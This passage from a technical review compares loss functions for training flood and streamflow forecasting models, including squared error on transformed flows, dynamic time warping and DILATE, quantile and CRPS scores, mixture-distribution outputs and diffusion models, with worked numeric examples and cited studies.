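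Gains in other tests vary widely. In *Flood Classification and Improved Loss Function by Combining Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues forecast water levels on a small mountain river, and their modified loss reduced the relative error of the peak by only 0.26%. *PACT* (2026), a study of coastal storm surges, added terms for the highest values and for the slope to the squared error. At the Battery station, the RMSE over the highest 1% of water levels fell by 11%. If the researchers picked those cases by the observed level, this measure would favor models that forecast too high, because it leaves out false alarms. *Evaluating loss functions for extreme streamflow predictions* (Papacharalampous, Marra and colleagues, 2026) compares a wide range of losses for extreme river flows, but the conference abstract gives no figures.

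A modeller can also keep the same loss and train a second model only on peaks, as in *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting*. One set of decision trees forecasts ordinary flow, another is trained only on peaks, and the system merges their forecasts. In the storm example, a model trained only on floods would forecast 120 every time. That is the right height if a flood comes, so the quality of the merged forecast depends on how well the system chooses when to use the peak model.

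### What square roots and logarithms shift

Transforming the flows before calculating the squared error moves weight the other way. Suppose a simulation is 1 too high on a day with a flow of 10 and 1 too high on a day with a flow of 100. Plain squared error counts both days the same. After taking square roots, the low-flow day counts roughly ten times as much, and after taking logarithms roughly ninety times. For a small error $e$ at flow $o$, the losses are approximately

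$$(\sqrt{o+e}-\sqrt{o})^2\approx\frac{e^2}{4o},\qquad (\ln(o+e)-\ln o)^2\approx\frac{e^2}{o^2}$$

If the simulation is instead 10% too high on both days, plain squared error gives the high-flow day 100 times the weight of the low-flow day. Taking square roots of the flows first reduces this to ten times, and taking logarithms gives the two days equal weight.

Lin (2023), in *Improving streamflow forecasting from the perspective of objective function*, tested LSTMs on 273 US catchments and found that days with little flow contribute little to a squared-error loss. The MSE-trained LSTM forecast low flows significantly worse than a shifted copy of the gauge record did. Lin proposes training several models, some with a loss for high flows and some with a loss for low flows, and combining them according to their strengths.

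The price is the lower forecast in the table. A network trained on square roots forecasts 41 for the storm, and one trained on logarithms forecasts 34, so both understate the expected volume. For square roots there is an exact correction:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{Y}]\big)^2+\text{Var}(\sqrt{Y})$$

In the storm example this is 41.2 + 8.8 = 50. But the correction needs that day's variance, which a network that outputs a single number doesn't provide.

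### Aligning two hydrographs

Weights and transforms still compare each day with the same day, so they keep the double penalty for a flood that comes slightly late. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets a simulated day match a different observed day. A path pairs the first days of both series, ends by pairing the last days, and at each step moves forward one day in one series or in both. DTW is the cost of the cheapest path $A$:

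$$\text{DTW}(s,o)=\min_{A}\sum_{(h,j)\in A}(s_h-o_j)^2$$

For the flood that comes a day late, the path with the smallest total squared error matches 20 with 20, 80 with 80 and 30 with 30. The only squared error is 400, because the path must also pair the last days, where the simulated flow is 30 and the observed flow is 10. Warping doesn't reduce the damped simulation's error, because its peak of 50 can't match a peak of 80 on any day.

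| Simulation | Total squared error | DTW |
|---|---|---|
| One day late | 6,600 | 400 |
| Damped | 1,000 | 1,000 |

DTW reverses the ranking, which suits a flood service that would rather have a late warning than none. But it can ignore timing errors entirely. On the ten-step river that is dry except for one flood, the same flood simulated on step 2 has a DTW of zero even if the real one came on step 9. DTW can also hide errors in volume. If the river stays at 80 for three days and the simulation reaches 80 for only one, the path pairs that one day with all three and the DTW is again zero, although a reservoir manager relying on the simulation would expect far too little water.

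Le Guen and Thome (2019), in *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models*, introduced a loss called DILATE that adds a charge for the shift in time. It has two parts:

$$L=a\,L_\text{shape}+(1-a)\,L_\text{time}$$

The shape part is DTW with a smoothed minimum. The ordinary minimum has kinks where the cheapest path changes, so they use

$$\text{min}_\gamma(c_1,\dots,c_m)=-\gamma\ln\sum_i e^{-c_i/\gamma}$$

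where $c_i$ is the cost of path $i$ and $\gamma$ is a small number. Every path now has some influence, and cheap paths have by far the most. The time part charges each pairing for its distance from the diagonal, with $k$ the number of steps in the forecast:

$$L_\text{time}=\sum_{h,j}\bar{A}_{hj}\,\frac{(h-j)^2}{k^2}$$

Here $\bar{A}_{hj}$ is close to 1 if the best-matching paths pair simulated step $h$ with observed step $j$, and close to 0 otherwise. The time part is 4/25, or 0.16, for the flood that comes a day late, because four pairings are one day apart, and 0 for the damped simulation. Modellers can change the penalty to weigh late forecasts more heavily than early ones, which would suit flood warning.

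The shape part of DILATE is in squared units of flow and the time part has no units, so the balance between them depends on how the modeller scales the data. With raw flows, a shape part of 400 would far outweigh a time part of 0.16, and DILATE would behave like DTW. The loss also needs whole sequences, so it can train a network that forecasts the next seven days at once, but not one that learns from batches of unconnected single days.

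Le Guen and Thome trained two kinds of network on artificial step changes, heartbeat recordings and hourly road traffic. Here are the results for their recurrent network on heartbeats. The rows use different scales, but lower is better in all of them.

| Score on test data | Trained on MSE | Trained on smoothed DTW | Trained on DILATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 21.2 | 75.1 | 30.3 |
| DTW (shape) | 17.8 | 17.1 | 16.1 |
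| Time distortion | 8.3 | 27.2 | 6.6 |

DTW alone made the timing more than three times worse. DILATE improved shape and timing but raised the MSE by 43%. On the traffic data, it tripled the simpler network's MSE, from 0.62 to 1.93. In three of the six experiments, the MSE with DILATE was statistically equal to the MSE with MSE training.

None of these series comes from a river. *Enhancing short-term algal bloom forecasting through an anti-mimicking hybrid deep learning method* is a closer test. It used the DILATE loss to forecast hourly chlorophyll, a measure of algae, in a reservoir on China's Jiulong River. The loss reduced the network's tendency to copy recent readings and made its forecasts of low peaks 10.57% more accurate. This is encouraging because river models that take gauge data as input also copy recent readings, but algae do not travel down a basin as a flood wave does.

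Alignment losses can also make a forecast flood sharper without adding any information about its date. For the flood that is equally likely to peak on day 3 or day 4, the average of the two possible hydrographs has a lower expected squared error than either one. But the average has a DTW loss of 1,650, while either hydrograph alone has an expected loss of only 200. A network trained on DTW would therefore forecast the peak on one of the two days, and its hydrograph would look as certain as if the date were known.

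### Forecasting quantiles and whole distributions

Forecasting a range of outcomes removes the need to commit. The quantile loss for level $\tau$ charges underestimates and overestimates at different rates:

$$\rho_\tau(x,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-x) & \text{if } y\ge x\\(1-\tau)(x-y) & \text{if } y<x\end{cases}$$

The forecast with the lowest expected quantile loss is the flow that the river will stay below with probability $\tau$. At $\tau=0.9$, forecasting 120 for the storm has an expected loss of 7, against 21 for a forecast of 50 and 27 for a forecast of 20. If a warning costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, the service should warn whenever the 90% quantile is above the flow the banks can hold.

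Averaging the quantile loss over all levels and doubling it gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a forecast distribution with cumulative probability $F$, it is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2dz=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. If the forecast is a single number, the second term vanishes and the CRPS is the absolute error. For the storm, the correct distribution (70% for 20, 30% for 120) has an expected CRPS of 21. The best single number, 20, has 30.

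A modeller can also emphasise floods more safely with the CRPS by counting only the part of the integral above a chosen flow, instead of weighting days by the flow that occurred. If the chosen flow is the bank height of 60, an honest forecast of a 30% flood chance has an expected score of 12.6, while exaggerating the chance to 60% worsens the expected score to 18.0. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) trained models of UK wind speeds with weighted scores of this general kind. The forecast probabilities became more reliable for extreme winds and less reliable for ordinary winds.

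Many river networks output a mixture of simple distributions. Klotz, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation with deep learning for rainfall–runoff modeling*, tested several versions on 531 US basins. For each day the network gives the weights $\alpha_k$ and the shapes of $K$ components, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density at the flow that occurred:

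$$L=-\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,p_k(o_t)$$

The most reliable version used three asymmetric Laplace distributions. Each has a sharp peak and two tails of different lengths, which suits a river that can rise much further than it can fall. In an example event, one distribution dominated at low flow, another as the river fell, and the third during rises and peaks, although the network was given no information about these parts of a hydrograph. RiverFormer uses the same kind of output.

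A forecast distribution can be reliable without being useful. If a model issued the river's long-term distribution every day, whatever the weather, 10% of flows would still fall below its 10% level, 20% below its 20% level and so on. Klotz and colleagues therefore also measured the width of the distributions. The network with the highest NSE, calculated from the mean of its distribution, gave distributions that were too narrow at high flows, so choosing between the networks by NSE would have favoured the one that understated the uncertainty of floods.

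### A smooth mean and realistic samples

A model that forecasts a distribution eases the conflict between accuracy and variability because it can supply two kinds of forecast. The mean of each day's distribution has the lowest expected squared error. If the distributions are exact, a value drawn at random from each varies as much as the river does, but its expected squared error is twice that of the mean. Adding random residuals to a mean forecast has a similar effect.

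A reservoir operator would use the means of the forecast distributions. Someone counting the days when the river is above its banks would use many draws from the forecast, as would a flood service that needs the chance of reaching 60. Neither has to increase the variability of a single forecast to match the observed flow, as KGE training does.

Klotz and colleagues report medians that show how much the mean of a forecast distribution leaves out. The table compares the mean of the three-part mixture with the single value that an ordinary LSTM outputs.

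| | Ordinary LSTM | Mean of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| NSE | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| KGE | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| alpha | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| High-flow bias | −4% | −17% |
| Peak-timing error | 0.29 days | 0.33 days |

The two networks had different settings, so the loss may not account for all of the difference. Even so, a user who kept only the mean would get a better NSE but forecast much lower floods. The mean's alpha of 0.82 is also below its correlation of 0.90, so it varies less than an exact conditional mean would.

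The likelihood loss may contribute. For a single normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the loss is $\ln\sigma+(o-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. The network can reduce the penalty for missing a flood by raising $\sigma$ on that day. An error of 20 with a $\sigma$ of 20 adds the same amount to the second term as an error of 2 with a $\sigma$ of 2.

Training a model to predict a distribution can also improve its single-value forecast. In *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026), the mean of a probabilistic river model had a higher KGE across gauges than both the deterministic version and RiverMamba. The deterministic version still consistently beat RiverMamba on flood F1. The paper attributes this to a component that explicitly moves water through the river network, which is a change to the model rather than its loss.

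### Why daily distributions don't fix the timing

Most of these networks give each day its own distribution and don't connect the days. Suppose a flood is equally likely to peak on day 3 or day 4, and the forecast distribution for each day is exactly right. The flow will be either 80 on day 3 and 30 on day 4, or 20 on day 3 and 80 on day 4. Drawing the two days separately gives a two-day flood a quarter of the time and no flood a quarter of the time, although exactly one flood day is certain. The five daily flows add up to 150 in both real outcomes, but to anything from 80 to 220 in the separate draws.

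The daily CRPS can't detect this, because each day's distribution is correct. The energy score can, because it replaces the absolute difference in the CRPS with the straight-line distance between whole hydrographs. Its expected value is 20.3 for a forecast that draws one of the two real hydrographs and 25.9 for one that draws each day separately.

Diffusion models generate the whole sequence together. *Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Modeling for Hourly Streamflow Prediction and Assimilation* (2025) describes one for 72 hours of flow. During training, the method adds random noise to real flow sequences in up to 1,000 steps, and the network learns to reverse the process using the weather, the basin's attributes and a reference daily flow. To make a forecast, it starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps. Repeating this from different noise gives other possible hydrographs, which differ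 in the size and timing of their peaks.

*HydroDiffusion* also generates all its daily lead times together, and its range of forecasts was more reliable than that of an LSTM-based diffusion model. Its skill at high flows remained limited, and even a model that produces coherent hydrographs needs accurate information about when rain will fall.

Generative models can also get rare floods badly wrong. *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) trained seven on daily flow at 64 small basins in the Ohio River system, then trained them further with a penalty on the most extreme outcomes. At one gauge, the error in the simulated distribution ranged from 0.26 to 479 before the extra training and from 0.13 to 0.58 after it. The estimated tail index at that gauge was 1.81. An index below 2 implies infinite variance, so if that estimate is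 right, an average squared error would not converge however long the record. These models reproduce the overall distribution of flow and don't forecast particular days.

*Scoring Rule-Based LSTM Model for Flow Forecasting* (Farmani, 2026) applies probabilistic scores to features of the hydrograph. The loss covers the curve of flows sorted by size and the rising and falling limbs, so it rewards realistic flow patterns without requiring the model to match each day's flow.

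### When the target is also the test

A high KGE is weaker evidence of a good model if the model was trained on KGE than if it was trained on another loss. Testing on new data guards against a network that has memorised its training record, but not against errors that KGE misses. On the Austrian rivers, for example, calibrating on KGE improved the score while the correlation barely changed.

However, Tyralis and Papacharalampous treat the loss as central to both fitting and testing, with good reason. A score that doesn't match what the forecast is meant to estimate can rank a worse forecaster first, as absolute error did in Gneiting's simulation.

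Both positions are right, but for different claims. To show that one model forecasts the mean better than another, a modeller should compare them on unseen data using the score that matches the mean. Showing that a model is good enough for flood warning requires evidence from measures it was not directly trained to optimise.

The usual reply is to also score the networks on measures they weren't trained on, and Le Guen and Thome used two. One of them, the Hausdorff distance, is the largest gap between a sudden change in either series, real or forecast, and the nearest sudden change in the other. On the heartbeats, DILATE reduced the time distortion, which it trains on, by 20%, but it reduced the Hausdorff distance by only 2%, well within the variation between runs. The follow-up, *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria* (2021), uses the same two measures.

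The Quebec study offers stronger evidence. Martel and colleagues calibrated HYDROTEL on KGE over the whole record, including the test years, but trained the LSTMs on a version of NSE without those years. The best LSTM still had the higher KGE in 95.5% of catchments. It also did better in 72.7% of catchments on annual maximum flows, which neither model was trained on directly and which are more relevant to bridge design.

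Scores held back from training must measure something different from the training score. RMSE, for example, adds nothing as a check on a model trained with NSE. The volume of the highest flows, the peak-timing error and the count of false alarms each measure something that squared error does not show separately.

Holding back basins tests whether a network can forecast rivers without gauges, and holding back the largest floods tests whether it can forecast floods beyond the record. Neither test replaces the other, because a network can do well on a new basin with ordinary floods and still fail in a record storm on a river it was trained on.

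All such checks become less reliable with repeated use. Klotz and colleagues suggest withholding some data for a time, because the test years of public datasets are open to everyone and modellers may tune their networks to them. Scores have the same problem. Peak-timing error is a good outside check because nobody can train directly on it. But a team that trains fifty networks and keeps the one with the best timing has optimized for that error, and would need to test the network on other floods to find out whether its timing is really better.
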